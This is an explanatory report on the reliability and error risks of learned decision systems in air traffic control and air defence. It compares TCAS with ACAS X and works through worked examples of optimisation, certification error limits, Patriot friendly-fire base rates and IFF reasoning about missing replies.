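# Reliability and Error Risks of Learned Decision Systems in Airspace and Weapons Control

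## What learned decision systems do in airspace and weapons control

Air traffic control and air defence both rely on machines that turn sensor data into decisions or advice, such as holding a flight on the ground, telling a pilot to climb or treating an aircraft as hostile. For decades engineers wrote the logic for these machines by hand. A learned decision system instead gets its logic wholly or partly from data, simulation or optimisation. Engineers collect examples, or they specify how aircraft behave and which outcomes are bad, and a computer works out a policy, which maps what the system knows about a situation to what it does or advises.

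The best-documented learned decision system in aviation is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems whose logic a computer calculated from a statistical model of air traffic. Its predecessor, TCAS, does the same job with hand-written rules, so the two are unusually well suited to comparison.

### The tasks, and what an error costs

A system that raises alarms can miss a real danger or alert when there is none. Tuning it to reduce one error usually increases the other, so it matters how serious each error is, which varies a great deal from task to task.

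Traffic flow management works minutes to hours ahead and limits how many aircraft head for the same airport or block of airspace at once. A false alarm delays flights unnecessarily, while a missed surge overloads a controller. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. A single controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, as many as 12 aircraft at a time. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, told the Senate that the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes before it, when traffic peaked at ten aircraft (Homendy, 2026, *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). AVweb reported that the measures the board adopted included time-based flow management to reduce such surges.

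Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and software warns them of developing conflicts. In the Washington accident, the software gave a warning about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and they answered that they did. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to notice an abnormal event, so 20 seconds is not much. An alarm that comes too late can do as much harm as no alarm, and false alarms take up the controller's attention.

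Last-minute collision avoidance takes over when separation has failed. Onboard equipment issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot to climb or descend, within perhaps 15 to 35 seconds of a collision, according to Aerospace America. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades the possible failures, and *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) gives the current grades for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. A missing or incorrect advisory is graded "hazardous", and a false one is graded "major", one step lower.

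False advisories are still a serious problem because they are so common. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts come when the two aircraft are safely and intentionally separated. In over four years of US monitoring, about half the advisories involved aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions, which is a normal procedure. Each false advisory may send a crew away from its assigned altitude, possibly towards a third aircraft, and gives pilots a reason to doubt the next. Pilots could not fly with a system that alerted all the time, well in advance, although Michael Castle, an engineer on the FAA's programme whom Rosenkrans quotes, pointed out that it would in theory be perfectly safe.

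Weapons-control tasks run in sequence, so an early mistake carries through to later tasks. Identification labels a radar track as friendly, civil, hostile or unknown, partly by using IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded interrogation that a friendly aircraft should answer. If the system misses a hostile aircraft, an attacker gets through. If it labels a friendly aircraft or an airliner hostile, the defenders may shoot it down. Threat ranking then orders the tracks by how soon and how much harm each could do. If a dangerous track ranks too low or a harmless one too high, attention goes to the wrong track first. Weapon assignment matches interceptors to tracks. A miss leaves an attacker with no interceptor aimed at it, while a false alarm uses a missile that the battery may need a minute later, or kills friendly forces or civilians.

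False alarms are therefore more serious in weapons control than in the cockpit. A false climb advisory usually causes some disruption and some loss of trust, but a false "hostile" label can lead to as many deaths as a missed threat, so designers cannot make the system more cautious by favoring one kind of error over the other.

### Four ways to obtain the logic

Engineers have four main ways to fill in a policy, and aviation has an example of each:

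- People write the rules. TCAS alerts when the projected time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small.
- An algorithm derives if-then rules from examples. Researchers have compressed collision avoidance tables into decision trees, which are nested if-then tests fitted to the table's entries.
- A computer calculates the best action for every situation in advance and stores the results in a table, as for ACAS Xa.
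- A neural network, a large adjustable formula, learns to reproduce good decisions. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained one to stand in for the much larger table of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft.

The first two each produce a rule base, a set of if-then rules that a person can at least try to read. In practice, the categories overlap. A table can supply training examples for a network, and a hand-written rule can override a table, as happens in ACAS X close to the ground.

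A learned system does not have to keep learning in service. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) doubted whether methods that change a system's behaviour with experience are suitable for equipment that regulators must standardise and certify. But a policy learned with such methods can be frozen and then tested like any other.

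Freezing a learned system does not help it handle conditions missing from its training. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions won easily.

### How TCAS works

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It interrogates nearby aircraft's transponders, which reply to radar signals with identity and altitude, and estimates each aircraft's position from the reply.

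TCAS then applies its rules in a fixed order. It divides the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) by the closing speed to get the time left. At five nautical miles and 600 knots, that is 30 seconds. It does a similar calculation for altitude. If both results fall under thresholds that depend on height, TCAS treats the intruder as a threat. It projects one climb and one descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of a g to 1,500 feet per minute, and that the intruder flies straight on. TCAS strongly favours the direction that avoids crossing the intruder's altitude, then picks the mildest instruction that leaves enough room.

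TCAS bases its advisories on a single predicted future, and pilots do not always follow it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend, against its TCAS advisory. The other aircraft was also descending, as TCAS had advised, and the logic did not reverse that advisory. Engineers later modified the logic to handle that situation.

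Patches of this kind accumulate. By 2010 TCAS contained rules "whose justification has been lost", as Kochenderfer and colleagues put it, and an attempt to correct one part of the logic had caused unexpected problems in others. Hand-written logic is readable in principle, but Castle said that only a small group of people really understood the TCAS logic.

### How ACAS X works

The designers of ACAS X put their effort into describing the problem and left the logic to a computer. The description takes the form of a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

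- states, the situations that can arise
- actions, here the possible advisories and "no alert"
- for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow one step later
- costs

"Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before.

In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) used five variables for a demonstration: the altitude difference, the time to closest approach, the vertical speed of each aircraft and the advisory already in force. Dividing altitude into steps of 100 feet, time into steps of one second and vertical speed into steps of 250 feet per minute gives 2.14 million states. They say a realistic version may need 10 million.

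Designers express their value judgements in the penalties and rewards they assign to outcomes. In the 2010 demonstration, an encounter has a penalty of C + λA, where C is 1 if the aircraft come into conflict, A is 1 if the system alerts, and λ is the penalty for an alert. The team set λ at 0.1 and called the choice arbitrary. Castle's illustration for ACAS X gave a near mid-air collision (two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) a weight of −1, an alert −0.01, and being clear of conflict a reward of 0.0001. With these weights, an alert is worth giving if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than roughly one percentage point. With an alert penalty of 0.1, the reduction would have to be roughly ten points. ACAS X also penalises reversing an advisory and demanding a steeper climb or descent.

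What remains is to find the action with the lowest expected cost in every state. If J(s) stands for the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

J(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

where c is the immediate cost and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Each J depends on the J of later states, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the costs are known, and works backward. The name for this is dynamic programming.

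### A grid small enough to solve by hand

A simple model of collision avoidance divides the sky into altitude blocks and counts down to the moment when two aircraft meet. If they share a block at zero, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1. Without an alert, the altitude difference stays the same with probability ½ and drifts up or down one block with probability ¼ each. A climb advisory adds one block to the drift, so the aircraft gains two blocks (¼), one (½) or none (¼). A descend advisory subtracts one block in the same way. Each step under an advisory carries a penalty of 0.1.

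In this example, a collision carries a penalty of 1 and a climb carries a penalty of 0.1. One step before the encounter ends, two aircraft at the same altitude have a ½ chance of colliding if neither acts, so the expected penalty is 0.5. Climbing reduces that chance to ¼ and the expected penalty to 0.35, so the system should alert. If the aircraft is already one block above the intruder, the expected penalty is 0.25 for doing nothing and 0.1 for climbing. If it is two blocks above, there is no risk of collision.

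Now go back one step and use those results. For level aircraft, waiting leads to a cost of 0.35 half the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages 0.225. Climbing costs 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.35 = 0.2375. Waiting is cheaper. From one block above, waiting costs ¼ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1375 and climbing costs 0.1 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.125, so here the climb is cheaper. One more round completes the table:

| Own aircraft's position | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left | Closest approach |
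|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks above | wait (0.044) | wait (0.025) | wait (0) | 0 |
| 1 block above | wait (0.125) | climb (0.125) | climb (0.10) | 0 |
| Level | wait (0.175) | wait (0.225) | climb or descend (0.35) | 1 |

The rows for positions below the intruder mirror these, with "descend" in place of "climb".

With two steps left (the middle column), the table gives an advisory to aircraft one block apart but none to aircraft that are level with each other, although the level pair is in more danger. An advisory to the level pair now would be a guess between up and down. The pair has an even chance of drifting apart within a step, and after that the right direction is obvious and the manoeuvre works every time.

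The margin between waiting and climbing is small enough that halving the penalty for an alert to 0.05 reverses the decision. With two steps left, climbing from level flight then carries a penalty of 0.15, compared with 0.175 for waiting. The decision therefore depends on a number someone chose, even when the aircraft's situation is the same.

On the real problem, the same procedure took about 10 minutes on one thread of an ordinary desktop computer in 2012 and used about 300 megabytes. It covers more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe without listing any of them.

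### What happens every second in flight

The optimisation is finished long before take-off. In flight, the system only has to find its current situation in the table. Because sensors are noisy, it keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible true situations. Once a second it predicts how that distribution has changed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the predicted probability of each situation by the probability of getting that measurement in that situation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

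Suppose the aircraft in the toy grid are level with three steps left, and the system waits. The predicted probabilities for the next step are ¼ for one block above, ½ for level and ¼ for one block below. The altimeter is right 80 percent of the time, one block too high 10 percent of the time and one block too low 10 percent of the time. If it reads "one block above", multiplying each predicted probability by the probability of that reading gives ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2 for above, ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 for level and zero for below. Dividing by their sum, 0.25, gives updated probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

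The system then weights the stored costs by these probabilities. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1375 + 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.155 for waiting and 0.1475 for climbing, so the system advises the pilot to climb. If the probabilities were split evenly between one block above and one block below, the expected cost would be 0.1375 for waiting and 0.225 for either advisory. The system would then stay silent, even though an alert is the right action in each of the two possible situations. TCAS works from a single best estimate, so it cannot account for how the probabilities are split.

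This weighting simplifies the problem by treating all uncertainty as if it would vanish at the next step, so it assigns no value to actions that would improve the information. Kochenderfer and colleagues accept this for collision avoidance because a climb or descent hardly changes how well the sensors work.

### What surprised the TCAS experts

The delay for level aircraft also appears in the full-sized calculation. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the best action against altitude difference and time for a simplified model, and found a notch in the alerting region where the aircraft were nearly level. TCAS has no such delay, and the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. It prevents some unnecessary alerts and some early commitments to a direction that the system would later have to reverse.

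Another plot covered an aircraft already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. It showed that the best action was sometimes to keep climbing through the altitude of an intruder above, because there was no longer time to pass below. The TCAS rules allow such crossings but are strongly biased against them.

Suspiciously, the same plots also showed that the policy gave no alerts in the last five seconds, even to aircraft about to collide. The simplified model assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would add a penalty without helping to prevent a collision. Some real pilots react faster, and the alerts return when the model allows for immediate responses. The version underlying ACAS X uses a wide range of response delays.

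On the plot, the notch and the late silence look similar because both are blank areas where a pilot would expect a warning. To tell them apart, someone had to ask why each area was blank. The notch came from a valid calculation that the experts had not made, while the late silence came from a false assumption that the optimiser had applied exactly.

### Which versions are standardised and flying

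By mid-2026 ACAS X had flown in tests, but no airline was using it. The standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, yet the NTSB found in its report on the Washington collision that no Xa systems had entered service. One obstacle was that European rules did not accept Xa until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they could not certify in Europe. A European Union (2025) regulation now allows either Xa or the latest version of TCAS.

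The remaining obstacle to adopting ACAS Xa is that almost nobody has to switch to it. The FAA stopped taking applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers are still allowed to build existing ones. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) quotes a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS who expects Xa between 2035 and 2040, because only completely new aircraft types will have to carry it. In 2026, Congress was debating bills that could lead to earlier adoption.

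The other variants are at different stages:

- Xo, an extension of Xa for operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, shares Xa's standard, which EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) updated for Europe.
- Xu, for larger uncrewed aircraft, has had a US standard since 2020 and flew on a NASA drone in 2014. FAA equipment rules that took effect in February 2026 include a class of radar meant to support it, according to Unmanned Airspace. ACSS plans to certify a version in 2027.
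- sXu, for small drones, has a US standard, which EUROCAE's *European Industry Position Report on RTCA SC-147 ACAS sXu* (2024) assessed for European use.
- Xr, for helicopters, was still in development when the NTSB reported. ACSS is aiming for around 2029.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, whereas validation means checking that the specification itself is right. For ACAS X, an engineer can verify that the table minimises the specified penalties under the specified traffic model, and that the avionics return the advisory the table prescribes. Both checks can succeed even if the penalty for an alert is badly wrong or the traffic model omits something pilots do every day.

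The designers did not model approaches to closely spaced parallel runways because these carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake, even though the aircraft fly near each other. When Kochenderfer and colleagues tested an early version of the collision avoidance system on such approaches, it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third, although it performed better than TCAS overall. The extra advisories resulted from the omission in the model, not from a fault in the optimiser.

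The 2010 report argues that building a system this way makes validation easier, because operational data can support a model of pilot delay or sensor error, and specialists can debate such a model more readily than thousands of interacting rules. It concedes that an engineer may not be able to understand the finished logic directly, so confidence has to rest on the method that produced it. The claim that validation is easier seems right for the parts of the model that somebody thought to include. The team found the issue with parallel approaches because it also replayed recorded traffic and simulated specific procedures.

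Some of the specification is not part of the optimisation. Close to the ground, both TCAS and ACAS Xa withhold instructions to climb or descend, under a fixed altitude rule applied in flight. The Washington collision happened at about 278 feet. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told investigators that either system, as designed, would have given the airliner's crew a traffic alert but no such instruction. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to evaluate whether the altitude limit for ACAS Xa can safely be lowered.

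## Setting the operating conditions and the tolerable error rate

An assessor starts by listing the harmful outcomes a system could cause, because how often it may fail depends on what a failure would do. For a collision avoidance system, the list would include missing, wrong and unnecessary advisories. For a missile battery, it would include firing at a friendly aircraft or an airliner and failing to fire at an incoming missile. The assessor then grades the severity of each outcome and sets a tolerable rate for it, per flight hour or per engagement.

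The tolerable error rate is partly a social choice. The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and point out that the same aircraft would have a different tolerable risk in commercial use than in military use.

### Civil aviation's scale

Civil aviation has made most of this choice in advance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance on certifying equipment for large airplanes, sorts failures into five classes and attaches a rate to four of them:

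| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

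The FAA grades a missing or incorrect advisory from ACAS Xa as hazardous, which allows about one such error in 10 million flight hours. It grades a false advisory as major, which allows about one in 100,000 flight hours.

These limits apply to malfunctions and design errors. They do not seem to cover most of the unnecessary advisories that pilots receive, which come from TCAS units that are working properly. The National Academies describe a separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as intended but encounter situations they cannot handle. A learned decision system also needs a limit for such errors, because it can make them without malfunctioning. In collision avoidance, the usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

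### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

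10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Every number in this calculation is a rough guess. The FAA keeps the result because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, but warns that it is not a target accident rate. The limit applies to each failure separately, so a new system with five catastrophic failure modes uses five of the notional 100 shares.

To be approved, a system must meet the numerical limit and, with narrow exceptions, have no single failure that could lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers therefore normally reach such low rates by designing systems so that several things must go wrong together to cause a catastrophe. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Two copies of one neural network do not fail independently,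 because they will misread the same input in the same way, so the second copy adds almost no protection against that error.

Complex software cannot be tested exhaustively, so the FAA instead accepts evidence that developers followed a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and testing it. The process is stricter where a malfunction would do more harm. Even in civil aviation, therefore, nobody establishes by measurement that a program's logic is wrong only once in a billion hours.

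### The gap between machine learning and aviation

George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies study, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems call for error rates of 10⁻⁹ (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The National Academies consider this gap essentially impossible to close with statistical learning alone.

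Accuracy is measured in errors per decision and aviation safety in failures per flight hour, which makes the gap between the two figures look smaller than it is. A system that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, and at 95 percent accuracy 180 of them would be wrong. To make only one error in a billion hours, it would need an error rate below 3 in 10 trillion decisions. In practice the requirement is looser, because a single second's error rarely causes an accident and other safeguards may catch the mistake. But for a system with 95 percent accuracy to meet the aviation standard, fewer than one in 100 billion of its errors could lead to an accident.

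An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of software that identifies airplane and helicopter parts. If 97 percent of the parts come from airplanes, and the software gets 99 percent of those right but every helicopter part wrong, its overall accuracy is still 96 percent. An assessor therefore needs a separate limit for each class of aircraft. Experts in the field have to choose the classes, since the data have no natural grouping for an algorithm to find.

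### How the US military grades software risk

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, dates from 2012, and AEDC, a US Air Force test complex, still bases its software rules on it (AEDC, 2026). The standard has four severity categories, and a single death is enough for the highest, "catastrophic". For most hazards, the assessor combines severity with probability and reads the risk level from a table. A catastrophic mishap with a probability below one in a million counts as a medium risk.

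Software gets different treatment because, according to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. The assessor instead combines severity with the amount of control the software has:

- Category 1 software acts on its own, and nothing can reliably step in before harm occurs.
- Category 2 software also acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. It also includes displays on which an operator must act immediately.
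- Category 3 software needs a person or another system to complete its command, and has redundant safeguards. It also includes software that informs critical decisions, with similar safeguards.
- Category 4 software provides safety-related information, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing.
- Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

The result determines how much checking developers must do. Software that can launch an interceptor can kill if it errs, so its severity is catastrophic. In categories 1 and 2, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. In category 3, they can omit the code analysis. If they don't do all the required work, the program manager must decide whether to pay for it or submit the risk for formal acceptance.

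Learned software fits badly into this scheme. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that the full set of checks is probably impossible for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe. They advise reducing the software's autonomy until it qualifies for category 3. That helps if the person or safeguard can stop a bad launch, but it does not lower the classifier's error rate, and Kroll and Berzins warn that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. An assessor should ask for evidence that the supervision works before accepting the lower category.

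None of this sets a maximum rate of wrongful engagements. *MIL-STD-882E* suggests missile firings as one possible denominator for a mishap rate, but the numbers it attaches to probability levels are examples, and the responsible authority can accept even a high risk. No public numerical limit seems to exist elsewhere, although classified specifications may contain one. The Pentagon's current targeting doctrine is not public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April and has not published.

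### What a small error rate means among 41,000 flights

Without an official limit, an assessor can still use figures from the 2003 Iraq war to work out what a given error rate would do in a real campaign. Over 30 days, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas protected by Patriot, a US air and missile defence system. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

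Let F be the number of friendly flights and H the number of hostile missiles. Let e be the probability of mistaking a friendly flight for a missile, and d the probability of detecting a real missile. Then

share of alarms that are false = F·e / (F·e + H·d)

Suppose a classifier catches every missile, so d is 1, and is wrong about one friendly sortie in 10,000. It raises 4.1 false alarms and nine true ones, so 4.1 out of 13.1 alarms, or 31 percent, are false. Other error rates give these results:

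| Errors per friendly sortie | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (95 percent accuracy) | 2,050 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.041 | 0.5% |

Keeping false alarms to 1 percent of all alarms would require an error rate of about one in 450,000. Better detection of missiles cannot help, because the calculation already assumes the classifier catches every one.

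The real outcome was close to the middle of the table. Patriot batteries fired at two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, after a chain of failures that included poor identification equipment. That is one wrongful engagement per 20,500 sorties. The batteries and their crews did not fire on more than 99.99 percent of friendly flights, but two of the 11 targets in these figures were friendly.

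A requirement that gives an error rate without saying "per sortie" or "per observation" could be out by a factor of 60. The Defense Science Board noted that with 60 Patriot units in the field, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million observations. An error rate of one in 10,000 per observation would then mean 246 false alarms, instead of the four expected at the same rate per sortie, and 96 percent of all alarms would be false.

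It also matters whether the limit applies to the number of false alarms or to their share of all alarms. With 900 missiles instead of nine, the classifier that errs on one sortie in 10,000 would still raise about four false alarms, but these would be under half a percent of all alarms. An operator would have much better reason to trust an alarm, but friendly pilots would be in just as much danger. A limit set per engagement permits more false alarms as the attack gets heavier, while one set per friendly sortie does not depend on the size of the attack.

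### Writing operating conditions that someone can check

Patriot's mostly automatic mode of operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board judged it "a poor match to the conditions" of 2003. A system's operating conditions, meaning the stated range of traffic, sensors, weather and opponents for which it is approved, should therefore include the ratio of friendly to hostile traffic.

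The FAA expects ordinary aircraft equipment to face conditions in service no harsher than those for which it qualified. Engineers can check that easily for heat or vibration. The National Academies point out that for a learned system, often only the training or test data define the range of conditions, and developers may have collected those data for another purpose. The system also has difficulty recognising when a new input is unlike anything in the data.

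The remedy is to write each condition as a quantity with a limit and a way to measure it. For an air defence classifier, with invented figures, that might look like this:

| Subject | Too vague to check | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | "Typical military traffic" | At most 150 tracks at once, by the system's own count |
| Traffic mix | "Wartime use" | At most 500 planned friendly sorties per expected missile, recalculated daily |
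| Identification | "IFF available" | At least 99 percent of known friendly aircraft answered correctly in the past hour |
| Weather | "All weather" | Radar clutter below the highest level in the test data |

Each line also needs an action to take when its limit is exceeded, such as taking the battery out of automatic mode. The line for the expected number of missiles is less reliable than the others because it rests on an intelligence estimate, which may be badly wrong. An adversary may also deliberately break the conditions that a guarantee depends on. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a computer that can guarantee a response time only if requests arrive no faster than a stated rate, which an adversary could exceed on purpose in a war.

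A system that meets its specification in every test can still fail in a different environment. Kroll and Berzins describe a targeting system that engineers test on land in a temperate climate and the military then uses near deserts, where dust clouds are common. Suppose it makes one error in 10,000 cases in clear air and one in 100 in dust. If dust accounts for 0.1 percent of the test cases, the overall error rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. If dust accounts for 20 percent of cases in service, the rate is about 21 in 10,000, roughly 19 times as high, even though the software is the same.

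Crews who work slightly outside the limits without consequences may come to regard the wider range as safe, so operators should log every excursion, including harmless ones.

### Choosing what to compare the system with

The advantages of a fixed limit, such as one in a billion flight hours, are that it does not depend on how bad the existing system is and that manufacturers know it in advance. For weapons, though, there is no public figure to adopt and no long record of civilian use to show that a chosen figure works. A limit that is too strict can also do harm, because a new system that halves the number of accidents but misses the limit would stay on the ground while the more dangerous existing one kept flying.

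Requiring a system to be no worse than the present one avoids that problem. This works well for collision avoidance because engineers can run TCAS and ACAS X through the same simulated encounters. They have to compare the systems separately in each situation, since the early version of ACAS X that beat TCAS overall also gave over a third more advisories on parallel approaches. The present system may also be a bad standard. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's IFF performed very poorly in 2003, as it had in many training exercises.

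Nobody knows the present error rate for rare events very precisely. If wrongful engagements occur independently, two in 41,000 sorties gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. More systematic records would narrow this range. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposal to give US defence staff and contractors a way to report AI systems that cause unintended harm or operate outside approved guardrails.

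The standard "no worse than a human" is easy to explain to the public but hard to turn into a number, because people's error rates change with workload, training and time pressure. The comparison also shifts once people start to use the system. Kroll and Berzins point out that hospital software that predicts sepsis changes doctors' judgement, so their earlier unaided performance is not comparable with that of doctor and tool together. Errors also spread differently, because a flaw in a learned classifier is present in every battery that uses it, whereas a tired operator endangers the aircraft near one battery.

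The best standard is probably a fixed ceiling combined with a comparison to the present system. The ceiling would limit the rate of the worst outcomes, such as shooting down an airliner, per friendly or civil flight. The new system would also have to match the present one for each class of aircraft and each set of operating conditions. Human performance is a reasonable baseline where people do the whole task today, if testers give them the same information and time to decide as the new system.

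## Checking how the system handles uncertain and missing information

Operating conditions describe the information a system should receive. In service, some of it will be wrong, late or absent, and an assessor needs to know what the system does then. Four different problems can arise:

- **Sensor noise** is error in a measurement. TCAS measures another aircraft's bearing too roughly to work out which way it is heading, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). More measurements usually help.
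- **Unknown intent** is uncertainty about what someone will do next. An aircraft may climb fast towards another and level off 1,000 feet below it, as planned. TCAS has no access to the plan and may issue an advisory anyway. Better sensors would not prevent that.
- **A missing input** is a value that never arrives, such as the altitude of an aircraft whose transponder does not report it. The right response depends on why the value is missing.
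- **An unfamiliar situation** is one unlike anything in training. Every input may be present and accurate, but the system's probabilities come from other situations.

Designers sometimes treat another pilot's unknown intentions as noise. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, represents them as random vertical accelerations that average zero. This is reasonable for a pilot who has not noticed the danger, but it would be a poor model of an attacker, who deliberately steers towards the target.

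### Why a value is missing

Let x be the missing value and z everything the system did record. Statisticians call x missing at random if

P(blank | x, z) = P(blank | z)

In other words, once the recorded information is known, the blank gives no further clue to the value. A plausible example is a transponder reply that happens to overlap with another. If the probability of a blank still depends on x, the value is missing for a reason related to the value itself.

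Filling blanks with an average is dangerous when the missing values differ systematically from the known ones. For example, if 80 aircraft fly at 10,000 feet and another 20 fly at 500 feet, where hills hide them from the radar, the average of the known altitudes is 10,000 feet. A program that fills in this average puts all 20 low aircraft 9,500 feet too high. The data then look complete, so checking for blanks won't reveal the error. If the 20 blanks had fallen at random, the average would have been about right for the group, though still wrong for individual aircraft.

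A collision avoidance system can avoid guessing by offering less when it knows less. The NTSB's report reproduces FAA guidance on the protection that a pilot gets from ACAS Xa, which depends on the other aircraft's equipment:

| What the other aircraft provides | What the pilot gets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No protection |
| An ADS-B broadcast but no transponder replies | Traffic alert only |
| Transponder replies without altitude | Traffic alert only, and none above 15,500 feet |
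| Transponder replies with altitude | Traffic alert, then an instruction to climb or descend |

This seems a sensible way to handle a missing altitude, since an instruction to climb based on a guess could cause a collision. The weak point is the first row, where an aircraft that provides no information looks the same to the pilot as empty sky, so the pilot has no sign that protection is missing.

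### What silence means in an IFF system

An enemy aircraft has no valid code with which to answer an IFF interrogation, so its reply is missing for a reason. Friendly aircraft sometimes fail to answer too. Assume that 5 percent of them do, and that enemies never answer. Both figures are inventions to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real enemy might manage to copy a code. With N friendly aircraft for every enemy, Bayes' rule gives

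P(friendly | silent) = 0.05N / (0.05N + 1)

If a friendly aircraft is one-twentieth as likely as an enemy to be silent, then at 4,000 friends per enemy there are 200 silent friends for every silent enemy. A silent aircraft is then 99.5 percent likely to be friendly. The 4,000-to-one ratio is a little below the ratio of sorties to missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, a silent aircraft is about 95 percent likely to be an enemy.

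| Friendly aircraft per enemy | Chance that a silent aircraft is friendly, interrogator working | The same, interrogator broken |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 50% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 50% |

A broken interrogator gets no reply from any aircraft, so a missing reply doesn't help distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and the last column depends only on the traffic mix. If friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, a program that doesn't account for a broken interrogator would report 95 percent confidence that an aircraft is hostile when the actual probability is 50 percent.

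Operators rarely know whether the interrogator works. If there is a 10 percent chance that it is broken, the probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy, at prior odds of one to one, drops from 95 to 87 percent. Operators can test the interrogator on aircraft known to be friendly. With a working interrogator, three in a row would fail to answer only once in 8,000 times, provided the failures are independent. After three such failures, an operator who initially put the chance of a fault at 1 percent should put it at about 99 percent. The interrogator may instead be working and the three aircraft all using yesterday's codes, but silence from other aircraft with those codes would then be just as uninformative.

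Repeating the question has the same limitation. If failures to answer are random and independent, a second attempt cuts the share of friendly aircraft that stay silent from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. At prior odds of 4,000 to one that the aircraft is friendly, a second silence then lowers the probability that it is friendly from 99.5 to 91 percent. If the cause is a dead transponder, however, repeating the question adds no information, no matter how many times it is done.

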